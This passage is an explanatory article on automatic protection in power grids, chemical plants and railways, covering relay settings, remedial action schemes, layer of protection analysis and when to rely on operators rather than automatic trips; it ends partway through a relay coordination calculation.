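# Automatic protection systems in power grids, industrial plants and railways as precedents for pre-authorized machine action

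## What automatic protection does and why nobody approves each action

Automatic protection systems disconnect, shut down or stop equipment when measurements show that a dangerous condition has begun. Electricity grids, chemical plants and high-speed railways depend on them. Engineers call the protective action a trip. In a trip, a circuit breaker may open, a valve may close or a train may lose its traction power. A trip may take a power station off the grid or strand several hundred passengers on a viaduct, and no person approves it at the moment it happens.

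Engineers decide months or years in advance what condition should trigger a protection device and what the device should then do. A pre-authorized action is one that a machine may take without further approval because people have already approved both the trigger and the response. Protective relays take such actions against short circuits, remedial action schemes against the loss of major power lines, safety instrumented systems against runaway industrial processes, and earthquake train stops against derailment.

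### Four systems at work

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, a conductor pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it, causing a short circuit, or fault, between two phases of the line. According to the preliminary findings in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), the fault drew 28.8 kiloamperes, and the protection at the two ends of the line cut it off within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), a primer from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, describes how this works. A relay measures voltage and current, detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line. In Virginia the breakers then reclosed automatically, as designed, in case the fault had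 gone. It was still there, so the relays tripped the line again after each attempt, and after about eighty seconds the line stayed open.

On 14 June 2004, a relay failure left a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Phoenix, Arizona, for about 38 seconds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded that other lines tripped in turn, and that all three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear station, 47 miles away, went off the grid along with six other generating units. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees grid reliability in the western states, later simulated the event. Its *Disturbance Simulation Report for the June 14, 2004 Westwing Fault* (2005) concluded that the reactors would have stayed on and the grid would have recovered if the fault had cleared before a limiter on the reactors' generators acted.

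Clearing a fault disconnects a line, and sometimes losing the line is more dangerous to the grid than the fault itself. The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming sends its power west over a few long lines. If some of them are lost while heavily loaded, the plant's generators produce more than the remaining lines can carry and can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A remedial action scheme at the plant detects the loss and trips some of the generators. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of losing two of the three largest lines. The grid stayed stable when the scheme tripped coal units within 5 cycles of the fault (83 milliseconds) and wind farms farther east within 8 (133 milliseconds). Without the scheme, the grid failed the regional performance requirements regardless of the plant's output. These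 results come from a planning study, so the times are those the engineers had to design for, not measurements from a real emergency.

In an imagined industrial plant, a chemical reaction in a closed vessel gives off heat, and the cooling fails. The reaction speeds up as it warms, the pressure climbs, and the vessel may burst unless something intervenes. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the equipment that runs the plant daily. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, the logic closes the feed valve and may open a vent. The designer has to know how long the pressure takes to climb from that limit to the most the vessel can withstand, because the system must detect the rise, process the signal and move the valves within that time.

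On 11 March 2011 a seismograph on the coast of Miyagi Prefecture, in north-eastern Japan, registered shaking above its set level. *The Appliance of Science* (Sawaji, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2013) reports that the warning system then cut the power over about 170 kilometres of the Tohoku Shinkansen, the high-speed line through the region, and that emergency brakes came on about three seconds later. Two trains in that section were running at about 270 km/h. They had slowed to about 100 km/h or less by the time the strongest shaking arrived; without the system they would have met it at close to full speed. All nineteen trains carrying passengers on the line that afternoon stopped without derailing.

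### How fast they act

Relays and the fastest remedial action schemes act in milliseconds, but few other protection systems do. The Virginia figure is typical of a healthy relay. NERC's *Incident Review* of a similar event in July 2024 reports that six successive faults on one line were all properly cleared, each in 42 to 66 milliseconds. Response times vary far more among schemes that act across a grid. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) bases the allowable time on the problem, and the slowest problem allows thousands of times longer than the fastest.

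| System | Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay and breaker, Virginia, 2026 | Start of fault to disconnection | 33–50 ms | Wharton |
| Relay and breaker, eastern grid, 2024 | Start of fault to disconnection | 42–66 ms | NERC |
| Jim Bridger scheme | Start of fault to generator trip | Within 83 ms (coal), 133 ms (wind) | Shah and colleagues |
| Remedial action schemes against sudden instability | Time allowed for the action | A few cycles; usually under 1 s | WECC |
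| Remedial action schemes against slow voltage collapse | Time allowed for the action | Several seconds | WECC |
| Remedial action schemes against overheating lines | Time allowed for the action | Up to several minutes | WECC |
| Shinkansen, 2011 | Power cut to emergency brake | About 3 s | Sawaji and colleagues |

The relay and railway figures are measurements, while those for remedial action schemes are design limits. Plant shutdowns have no standard time because the time depends on the process, but a large valve commonly takes seconds to close.

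An action time also means different things in different systems. A breaker ends the danger on a line when it interrupts the fault, but applying a train's brakes only begins to reduce the danger. A train at 270 km/h takes far longer to stop than the system takes to command the stop, so the seconds saved in detection matter on the railway.

Protection systems trip without human approval largely because they must act so quickly. Fifty milliseconds is shorter than a human reaction, and a dispatcher would need longer still to read an alarm and decide whether to believe it. In three seconds an operator could press a button but could seldom judge whether to press it. But an operator may have several minutes to respond to an overheating line, so a utility needs a reason other than speed to automate that response.

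### Where the human decision went

People make the decision in advance and write it as a rule. One scheme on WECC's list of major schemes trips generation at the Huntington plant if certain lines are lost while the lines parallel to them are heavily loaded. The loss of the lines is the trigger, and tripping generation is the response. The heavy loading determines when the scheme is armed, meaning switched into readiness only while the conditions that call for it exist. If the same lines failed on a night with light load, the right response would be to do nothing.

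At Jim Bridger the rule is a calculation. For each line loss it covers, the scheme works out how much generation to trip:

G = K × (F − AL) − X

Here F is the power flowing west from the plant, and AL is the arming level, in effect the flow above which the scheme trips generation for that particular loss. X is the generation the scheme has already tripped in the last five seconds, and K is a correction that usually equals one. To take invented figures, if 2,200 megawatts are flowing west, the arming level is 1,700 and nothing has been tripped yet, the scheme would trip 500 megawatts. If the result is zero or less, it trips nothing.

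The scheme recalculates up to 64 arming levels every 200 milliseconds, but it follows rules that people set in advance. Engineers derived the coefficients from system studies and stored them in tables, one for each season. Operators can choose in advance which coal units the scheme should trip first. Planners also set limits that apply whatever the calculation gives. As Shah and colleagues explain, the scheme may trip no more than two coal units in a single pass, and no more than a fixed amount of wind power. The plant's permission to run also depends on the scheme. If the scheme fails completely, output must come down to 1,300 megawatts, against a path rating of 2,400.

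So people still choose the trigger, the action and the limits on the action. The machine contributes only measurement and arithmetic at the moment of the trip. WECC's guide calls for designers to set a minimum action for each emergency and, where it matters, a maximum, because tripping too much can violate the same performance standards as tripping too little.

People are also accountable for the result. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the reliability of the US bulk power grid. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved rules that require a regional coordinator to review every new or modified scheme before it enters service, and a planner to evaluate it again at least every five years. After each operation, correct or not, the owner must analyse what happened and report the results to the coordinator. If the scheme proves deficient, the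 owner must submit a plan to correct it and carry out that plan.

People are also responsible for the decision to switch protection off. On 26 February 2008, a field engineer in Miami who was diagnosing faulty equipment disabled both levels of its protection while it was live. A fault followed, and according to FERC (2009) it lasted about 1.7 seconds, more than thirty times as long as the fault in Virginia, before protection elsewhere on the grid cleared it. FERC (2010) put the losses at 22 transmission lines, 4,300 megawatts of generation and 3,650 megawatts of customer load. Neither the system operator on duty nor the regional coordinator knew that any protection was off. FERC took up the case in its first joint enforcement effort with NERC, under a law that allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

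### Two ways of being wrong

In protection engineering, dependability is the degree of certainty that a device acts when it should, and security is the degree of certainty that it does not act when it should not. (Protection against attackers is called cybersecurity.) NERC also counts a trip slower than designed as a failure of dependability, and a trip faster than designed as a failure of security.

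Grid engineers call either kind of failure a misoperation. ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States. Its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes a serious misoperation from 2024, in which protection failed to trip a generator during a fault because personnel had left an error in the equipment. In plants and on railways, engineers call a needless shutdown a spurious trip.

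The two aims conflict because a relay sensitive enough to detect weak faults may also trip on healthy load. Suppose a relay trips a line whenever the current passes a fixed number, its setting. The line carries up to 1,000 amperes on an ordinary day, and 1,300 for a few hours when a neighbouring line is out of service. A short circuit close by would draw many thousands of amperes, but a weak one at the far end, through a tree branch, might draw only 1,200. With the setting at 1,500, the relay doesn't trip on healthy load, but it also misses the weak fault. Lowering the setting to 1,100 lets the relay detect that fault, but also makes it trip on the 1,300 amperes of healthy load, when the grid has already lost one line and can least spare another.

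No current setting solves this, because the weak fault draws less current than the heavy load, so any threshold low enough to trip on the fault will also trip on the load. Adding a second measurement that distinguishes faults from loads can improve both dependability and security, and much of the work of setting relays is finding one. Where some overlap remains, somebody has to decide whether to risk missing a fault or tripping on a normal load.

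That choice depends on the harm each mistake can do. A needless train stop delays passengers, while a missed one may kill them, so there is reason to make the trigger sensitive. A scheme that can take large generators off the grid does real damage when it acts without cause, so WECC's guide tells designers to emphasize security in the devices that detect the emergency. Designers of plant shutdown systems put numbers on both errors.

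### Safe states

The balance also depends on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition, known in advance, in which the hazard is removed or much reduced. A reactor vessel usually has one, with the feed shut, the pressure relieved and the reaction dying down. A train's safe state is standstill. Both states cause some trouble, since the plant must restart and the passengers may have to walk, but the designer can build the system to enter them when the situation is unclear.

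A single power line is also safe when disconnected, but a whole grid usually has no safe state. Its generators must match customers' demand from moment to moment, and when one line disconnects, its power shifts at once to others. Turning everything off would remove the electrical hazard but cause the blackout that the protection exists to prevent. This is why Jim Bridger's planners capped the number of units the scheme can trip in one pass. WECC's guide likewise warns that a scheme must not drop so much generation that customers elsewhere are automatically disconnected.

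Even a correct trip can disturb the rest of the system. In Virginia every relay worked as designed, but during the fault and the reclosing attempts, nearby data centres moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to their own backup supplies. Voltage and frequency rose across the area, and further automatic switching and operator action brought the voltage down. The consequences were worse in San Diego in 2011. FERC and NERC (2012) describe a scheme designed to separate the city's grid from its northern neighbour when the link between them carried too much power. After the scheme separated them, the San Onofre nuclear units went offline, and all of San Diego and the adjoining part of Mexico lost power.

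## Deciding which actions to hand to the machine

An industrial plant can usually be made safe by shutting it down, but a plant that shut down at every disturbance would rarely run, and its operators can correct many disturbances themselves. Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals, oil refining and paper, follow a written procedure to decide which responses to automate. They list what could go wrong, work out how quickly each accident would develop, and calculate how much protection an automatic trip must add to the plant's other safeguards.

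The international standard for this work is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition, which the IEC has since revised.

### The hazard study

The procedure begins with a hazard study, in which a team goes through the plant part by part and asks how each could fail. For every possible accident it finds, the team records the causes, including human errors, and estimates the likelihood and consequences. It considers start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also records its assumptions, such as how often equipment fails and where it relies on someone to step in.

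Sometimes the study leads to a change that makes protection unnecessary. According to the 2003 text, the best remedy is usually a process that is safe by design. If a vessel can withstand the highest pressure its contents could reach, nobody has to decide whether a person or a machine should shut the feed valve.

### Process safety time

For each remaining accident, engineers estimate the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the British equipment users' association EEMUA, defines this as the period between a failure and the accident that follows if no safety function acts.

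Suppose the cooling fails on the reaction vessel described earlier, and the vessel would burst five minutes later. Those five minutes are the process safety time. If the pressure takes three minutes to reach the trip limit, the sensors, logic and valves have only two minutes to work. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, divides the interval the same way and gives times from a few seconds to several minutes for cases in which hot steam loses its cooling spray.

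Engineers often use a rule of thumb that a trip should respond within half the process safety time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) questions the basis for this rule. In the example, half of the five-minute process safety time is 150 seconds, but only 120 seconds remain once the pressure reaches the limit, so a trip could obey the rule and still act too late. A member of the IEC 61511 committee said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that engineers often misuse the term "process safety time", so the committee was drafting a separate term, "maximum equipment response time".

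### Layer of protection analysis

The next step, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), estimates how often the accident would happen with the plant's existing safeguards. *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Layers of Protection*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), traces the method to a 1997 workshop and a 2001 book. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the initiating event, the failure that starts the sequence, by the chance that each safeguard fails. For a safeguard that acts only when needed, this chance is its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

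Suppose a fault in the plant's ordinary control system shuts off the cooling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A relief valve should then vent the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. An alarm also sounds, and the operator fails to stop the reaction 1 time in 10. Without an automatic trip, the expected frequency of a burst vessel is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

That is once in 10,000 years. The company has decided to tolerate no more than 5 in a million years, so the accident would still happen twenty times too often. The largest PFD the trip may have is the tolerable frequency divided by the expected one:

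0.000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.05

If the operator has only 40 seconds between the alarm and the accident, the analyst can no longer count on the operator to respond. The analyst must set the operator's chance of failing to 1, so the automatic trip has to be ten times as reliable.

| | Operator counted | Operator has 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Control failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
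| Chance that the operator fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| Accidents a year without a trip | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Tolerable accidents a year | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Largest PFD allowed for the trip | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Safety integrity level | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

The last row gives the safety integrity level (SIL), a band of required reliability. For trips that act only on demand, the bands in the Bureau of Indian Standards text are:

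| Level | PFD | How often the trip may fail when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 time in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The bands are wide, so a designer needs the calculated PFD as well as the level. A trip with a PFD of 0.09 belongs to SIL 1, but in the first case above it would allow nearly twice the tolerable number of accidents. Designers should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant. If the analysis calls for SIL 4, they should first consider changing the process or adding other safeguards.

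The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm uses the same sensor whose fault upset the control system, the alarm will fail whenever that sensor does. The analyst should then put the alarm's chance of failing at 1 instead of 0.1.

After petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield in southern England in 2005 and the vapour exploded, British regulators and industry set out rules for safeguards in the guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A safeguard must be effective, independent of the others and open to checking. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time. An alarm alone does not qualify, because someone still has to decide on the response and a valve still has to close. Analysts normally consider the automatic trip last, after counting the other safeguards.

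### When a person counts as a safeguard

The operator in the first case reduced the risk tenfold, which is usually the most that analysts allow for a person. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that a company relying on an alarm and an operator for more than a tenfold reduction must manage the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) adds that LOPA lets the analyst count only one human response in each accident sequence, and only if it is the best available option.

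The operator must also be there and free to act. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, excludes sites that are not continuously staffed and operators who are busy with another critical job, such as unloading a tanker. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* adds that the person who responds must not be the one whose mistake started the sequence. The response also needs a clear alarm, written steps and training.

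Sources agree less on how much time a person needs. The Petro Solutions puts the typical minimum for a control-room response at 10 to 15 minutes. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* gives an example in which an operator has two minutes to close a valve by hand after a high-temperature alarm. The response may count if tests and training show that operators can consistently complete it in that time. A fixed minimum is easier to apply and allows time for confusion, while relying on tests depends on how closely they resemble a real emergency.

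### The thirty-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators give operators longer to act. Under the rule that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically if a fault could become dangerous within about 30 minutes, and the plant should need no human action for roughly that long. European regulators apply the same figure to reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

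ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operators receive an indication that the safety system is needed, while the European rule counts them from the initiating event. During this period, operators may start a safety system themselves or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. If analysis shows that operators would need longer than 30 minutes to diagnose a particular fault, the designer must use the longer time.

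ONR also accepts times shorter than half an hour for some simple tasks. For example, a crane driver is already controlling the load and can see what has gone wrong, and the safe response is always to stop.

In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives designers criteria for calculating the minimum time to allow for an operator to act. According to GlobalSpec, a library of engineering standards, they use the result to determine whether an operator may perform an action or a machine must. Designers can be tempted to allow too little time, since relying on a person can spare a plant some equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) warned that more plants were making changes that might wrongly count on operators in place of automatic systems.

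The commission had itself considered requiring more automation. In the assessment behind NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the commission's staff assumed that trained operators under stress fail 1 time in 100 and automatic controls 1 time in 10,000. They estimated that new criteria and the resulting automation would cost $72 million across 143 plants. They also warned that a more detailed analysis could change the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the commission closed the matter without new requirements, after its staff concluded that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

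### Where the numbers come from

The commission's staff assumed that a stressed operator fails 1 time in 100, while a process engineer would normally assume 1 in 10. Critics of LOPA say that many of its inputs are guesses of this sort. After Buncefield, companies running British fuel depots sent HSE their analyses of how likely their tanks were to overflow. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined fifteen of these analyses, taking the companies' descriptions of their sites at face value.

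Many of the fifteen studies used figures from tables in the standard without showing that they suited the site. They usually put the operator's chance of missing an alarm at 0.1, without evidence. The estimated chance that escaping fuel would catch fire ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. One study put the total frequency of initiating events at 0.000235 a year and another at 11.8, about 50,000 times as high. The sites differed, and the companies may have counted different things, but differences between the tanks alone are unlikely to explain such a gap.

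Some studies also counted the same safeguard twice. One listed the failure of the automatic tank gauge as an initiating event, then counted the alarm from that gauge as protection against it. Only one of the fifteen studies tested how a wrong input would change its result, and it varied only one number.

Testing the worked example this way shows how much the inputs matter. One depot assumed that a level instrument failed 0.2 times a year and that an operator failed to answer an alarm 3 times in 10. Chambers and colleagues found the first figure plausible and the second reasonable for an operator with nothing else to do. With these figures in place of the originals, the example gives 0.0006 accidents a year without the trip. The trip's PFD must then be about 0.008, which moves it from SIL 1 to SIL 2, even though the calculation still includes the operator's response.

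How an analyst combines causes can have a similar effect. If a pump failure also stopped the cooling 0.1 times a year, and the same safeguards applied, the expected number of accidents would double and the trip's PFD would have to fall to 0.025. An analyst who compared each cause separately with the full target would miss this stricter requirement. Chambers compares the two approaches in a later paper and calls the choice between them a common issue.

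Practitioners reply that analysts can compensate for poor data by using figures from their own site, justifying each one and choosing the more cautious value when in doubt. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* follows this approach. For factors such as the chance of ignition, it describes what the analyst should consider and mostly avoids giving numbers, because users tend to copy published values and ignore the attached warnings. AIChE instead gives more guidance on choosing a value for each initiating event and safeguard.

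IEC 61511 also requires a company to assume that its ordinary control system will fail dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, unless the company builds and manages that system to the standard's requirements. This applies even if the site's own records show fewer failures, so the 0.1 in the worked example is close to the lowest figure an analyst could use. Companies can avoid some of the arithmetic by using other methods in IEC (2016) to set the level, such as a matrix of safety layers.

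These answers deal better with equipment than with people. A company can count valve failures over many years, but it may never have seen an operator face a particular emergency. Chambers and colleagues recommend formal methods for estimating human error, while HSE cautions that such methods need experts and are open to mistakes. Crediting the operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk is a cautious response to that ignorance, though a badly placed or overworked operator may not achieve even that.

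The depots' own conclusions were more cautious than their figures. At eleven of the fifteen, overflow protection depended on two alarms, each needing a person to respond. Eleven studies recommended a new or replacement system with a SIL rating, typically one that would close the inlet valve automatically. The reviewers considered this a good position, given the problems they had found in the calculations.

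### Four conditions for automating

Engineers have good reason to automate an action when a person would have too little time to act, instruments can measure the trigger, the designers know a safe action in advance, and the plant can tolerate a spurious trip. IEC 61511 requires the specification for each trip to address all four conditions by stating the response time, the measurements and their trip points, the safe state, and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips.

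The time available to respond often determines whether an action should be automated, but a person with plenty of time may still not be reliable enough. If the other safeguards leave a risk fifty times too high and an operator can reduce it only tenfold, it is still five times too high, however slowly the accident develops. This can justify automating a response even when there are several minutes to act, as when a power line overheats.

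A measurable trigger is easier to find for some dangers than for others. An instrument can measure the level of petrol in a tank directly. Once the petrol has escaped, a detector has to be where the vapour goes, and *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* notes that such detectors have historically not been very reliable. A person may smell petrol but usually can't tell which tank it is coming from. A trip triggered by the tank level avoids both problems and acts before the spill.

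The safe action must remain safe when other equipment acts at the same time. Opening a relief valve may be right for one vessel, but if many vessels release gas together, they can overload the flare that burns it off. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore requires designers to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous in combination. Where the right action depends on a diagnosis that nobody can make in advance, designers have to leave the decision to people and give them time to make it. If designers can't show that people would manage this, ONR expects a change to the plant or how it runs, so that its safety no longer depends on them.

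A needless trip loses production and can also create a new danger. At a fuel depot, for example, an automatic valve may close while a ship is still pumping petrol towards it. Chambers and colleagues point out that the studies generally did not mention this difficulty. At one of the depots, staff answering the alarm were to have the ship's pumps stopped before they shut the valves on shore.

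## Setting a relay so that it disconnects only the faulted equipment

A relay, unlike a plant trip, has to disconnect one part of a working system and leave the rest running. High-voltage lines form a mesh with enough spare capacity to lose any one of them. Phase to Phase, a Dutch maker of grid-analysis software, explains that the mesh can keep operating undisturbed if relays quickly disconnect only the faulty component. If a relay also disconnects a healthy line, the mesh may have no spare capacity left. The engineer setting a relay must therefore decide which measurements count as a fault, how far away the fault may be, and how long the relay must wait in case another relay is better placed to clear it.

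### Recognizing a fault

An overcurrent relay trips when the current exceeds its setting. Heavy load can also exceed it, as on the line that sometimes carried 1,300 amperes, and so can the brief surge a transformer draws when switched on. Electrical Engineering Portal notes that a short delay gives harmless overloads time to pass. It is also hard to locate a fault from the current alone. A fault at the far end of one line draws almost the same current as a fault just inside the next, yet different breakers should clear them.

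A distance relay measures voltage as well as current and divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. Each kilometre of a line has a nearly fixed impedance, and a short circuit pulls the voltage at the fault towards zero, so the apparent impedance during a fault is roughly proportional to the distance from the relay to the fault.

For example, a 230-kilovolt line 100 kilometres long with an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre has a total impedance of 40 ohms. In normal service the voltage between each phase and the ground is about 133 kilovolts, so at a load of 1,000 amperes the relay measures about 133 ohms, far more than the impedance of the whole line. If a short circuit halfway along the line draws 4,000 amperes and the voltage at the relay falls to 80 kilovolts, the relay measures 20 ohms, the impedance of 50 kilometres of line.

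Heavy load also lowers the apparent impedance, especially when the voltage sags. The relay can usually distinguish load from faults by timing, because load current rises and falls almost in step with the voltage while fault current lags well behind it. ENTSO-E's *Best Protection Practices for HV and EHV AC-Transmission Systems* (2018), a guide from Europe's association of transmission operators, recommends this feature, called load encroachment, along with a margin of at least 30 per cent above the highest operating current.

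A power swing can also bring the impedance into the tripping range. After a large disturbance, generators may speed up and slow down against one another, making voltages and currents rise and fall even though no line is damaged. The impedance changes gradually during a swing but abruptly when a fault begins, so a relay can detect the difference and block its own trip. The block reduces dependability, because the relay may not trip if a real fault occurs during the swing. ENTSO-E therefore advises engineers to use the block only where a detailed study shows the need, to limit it to a few seconds, and to ensure that any short circuit lifts it immediately.

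The relay's own wiring can also cause a false alarm. If the small breaker in the voltage-measuring circuit opens, the relay measures almost no voltage while load current still flows, as it would during a short circuit right beside it. The relay should block itself when the voltage signal disappears, and an emergency overcurrent function should normally take over.

Distance relays can also miss real faults. GE Vernova (2025) describes a line fed by a source with eight times the line's impedance. Faults on this line draw little current, so the relay needs more time to decide securely and detects faults poorly near the end of its range. For short lines with a weak source, the company suggests considering a differential relay instead.

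A line differential relay compares the current at the two ends of a line, since current that enters a healthy line at one end must leave it at the other. Relays at both ends measure the current and exchange their measurements over a communication link. If 1,300 amperes enter and 1,300 leave, the line is carrying load, however heavy. If only 100 leave, the other 1,200 are flowing into a fault. The relays can therefore detect the weak fault through a tree branch that no overcurrent setting could separate from heavy load.

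A differential relay may trip needlessly when one of its measurements is wrong. A severe fault elsewhere can saturate a current transformer, the sensor that scales the current down for the relay, so that the relay reads too little current at one end. Bad data from the far end can create a similar false difference, and in 2025 differential relays disconnected a healthy line in Chile. If the communication link between the ends fails, the relay can't compare them. For the highest voltages, ENTSO-E recommends at least two fast protections on each line, either two distance relays or one distance and one differential relay.

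The precautions are stricter for a busbar, the set of heavy conductors that joins the lines inside a substation. A needless trip there disconnects every line on that section. Operators therefore normally require two separate conditions before a busbar relay trips, for example a current difference in the section and another across the whole substation. This makes needless trips less likely, but a necessary trip can be blocked if either check fails to detect the fault.

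### Limits in space and time

The current transformers mark the boundary of the area that a differential relay protects. A distance relay has no such boundary, so engineers divide its range into zones, each with a reach and a delay.

| Zone | Usual reach | Usual delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–90% of the line | None added | Clear most faults on the line at once |
| 2 | About 125% of the line | 0.2–0.6 s | Cover the rest of the line and back up the busbar at its far end |
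| 3 | Beyond the end of the longest line that starts at the far busbar | Often about 1 s | Back up relays and breakers at the next substation |

The reach of zone 1 comes from a manufacturer's guidance in *Grouped Protection Elements*, and the figures for zone 2 come from *Application of Settings*, both on ManualsLib, an online library of equipment manuals. Practice varies, and the defaults in Phase to Phase's *Distance protection* are 85 per cent for zone 1 and 115 per cent for zone 2. The delay for zone 3 depends on how many other relays must have time to act first. ENTSO-E found that the slowest stage of protection in some regional grids waited from 0.6 to 5 seconds.

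Zone 1 stops short of the end of the line because the relay can't locate a fault exactly. If a relay set to cover all of the 100-kilometre line had an error of 5 per cent, it might trip at once for a fault 4 kilometres into the next line. Kasztenny's *Settings Considerations for Distance Elements in Line Protection Applications* lists sources of error including the voltage and current sensors, the data on the line's impedance, the resistance of the fault and the influence of parallel lines.

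Suppose the 100-kilometre line runs from substation A to substation B, and a 60-kilometre line continues from B to C. For the relay at A, zone 1 covers the first 85 kilometres, and zone 2 reaches to 125 kilometres with a 0.4-second delay.

A fault 50 kilometres from A trips the relay there immediately. If the fault is 95 kilometres away, the relay at A must wait, but the relay at B, the other end of the line, is only 5 kilometres from the fault and trips immediately. A signal from B can let the relay at A trip without the delay, and ENTSO-E recommends such communication links so that relays can clear a fault quickly anywhere on a line.

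A fault 110 kilometres from A lies on the next line, 10 kilometres beyond B. The relay at A starts timing, but the next line's relay should clear the fault in about a tenth of a second, after which the relay at A resets. The relay at A trips only if the fault is still there at 0.4 seconds. It may therefore act immediately on faults along most of its own line, but may act on faults on the next line only after that line's protection has had time to work.

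This arrangement can fail if the next line is short. If the line from B to C were only 20 kilometres long, zone 2 at A would reach past C. A fault near C could then be in zone 2 for both A and B. If their delays were equal, both relays would trip together, so the engineer would have to lengthen the delay at A.

### When the breaker does not open

A relay can trip correctly and still fail to clear the fault because the breaker sticks. Operators often install duplicate relays, batteries and trip coils, but the duplicates all act on the same breaker.

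Breaker-failure protection guards against a breaker that fails to open. It starts a timer when the relay sends its trip signal, and if current is still flowing when the timer runs out, it trips all the adjacent breakers. For example, if the relay signals 20 milliseconds after the fault begins, the breaker should interrupt the current by 60 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the timer runs out at 150 milliseconds and the adjacent breakers finish opening by about 200 milliseconds. A shorter wait would clear the fault sooner, but might black out a section of the substation when a breaker was only slow. ENTSO-E limits the whole sequence to 250 milliseconds in one passage, but in another it allows 300 milliseconds at the highest voltages and 500 milliseconds at lower ones.

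Relays at the next substation provide further backup. NERC's *Transmission System Phase Backup Protection* (2011) compares this remote backup with backup in the same substation. Remote relays share no components with the local ones, so they can still act if several local systems fail together. But they must allow time for the local relays to act first, and they usually disconnect more of the grid, sometimes including the whole substation and the customers along the lines that feed it. In Miami in 2008, the local protection was switched off, and protection elsewhere took 1.7 seconds to act.

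Remote backup also brings a relay closer to tripping on normal load. In the example, the impedance from A to C is 64 ohms, with 40 ohms from the first line and 24 from the second. If a power station at B doubles the current flowing towards a fault at C, it also doubles the voltage drop along the second line. The relay at A then measures 40 + 48 = 88 ohms, so its zone 3 must reach at least that far. When the voltage is 10 per cent low, a load of 1,400 amperes gives an apparent impedance of about 85 ohms. A relay that checked only the size of the impedance would trip on that load after its delay.

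ManualsLib recommends reshaping the zone, or using load encroachment, so that the relay excludes the impedances that heavy load produces. This helps only up to a point, but NERC acknowledges that its requirements on how much load a relay must tolerate, adopted after such relays contributed to the 2003 blackout, significantly limit the backup that some relays can provide.

### Making two relays trip in the right order

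Many local networks carry power outward from one substation through a chain of lines. Utilities can protect these lines with overcurrent relays and make the relay nearest the fault trip first. The relays often follow a standard curve, on which a larger current gives a shorter delay. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* gives the basic curve, and Protecta, a relay manufacturer, includes the multiplier by which an engineer adjusts it:

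t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the time to trip in seconds, and I is the current the relay measures. The relay starts timing when I exceeds Is, the setting current, or pickup. TMS is the time multiplier setting, which scales every delay by the same factor. The numbers 0.14 and 0.02 fix the shape of the curve.

Suppose a downstream relay protects one branch and has a pickup of 400 amperes. An upstream relay carries the load of several branches, so its pickup is 800. A short circuit on the branch draws 4,000 amperes through both, which is 10 times the downstream pickup and 5 times the upstream one. If the downstream TMS is 0.1, that relay trips after:

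0.1 × 0.14 / (10^0.02 − 1) = 0.30 s

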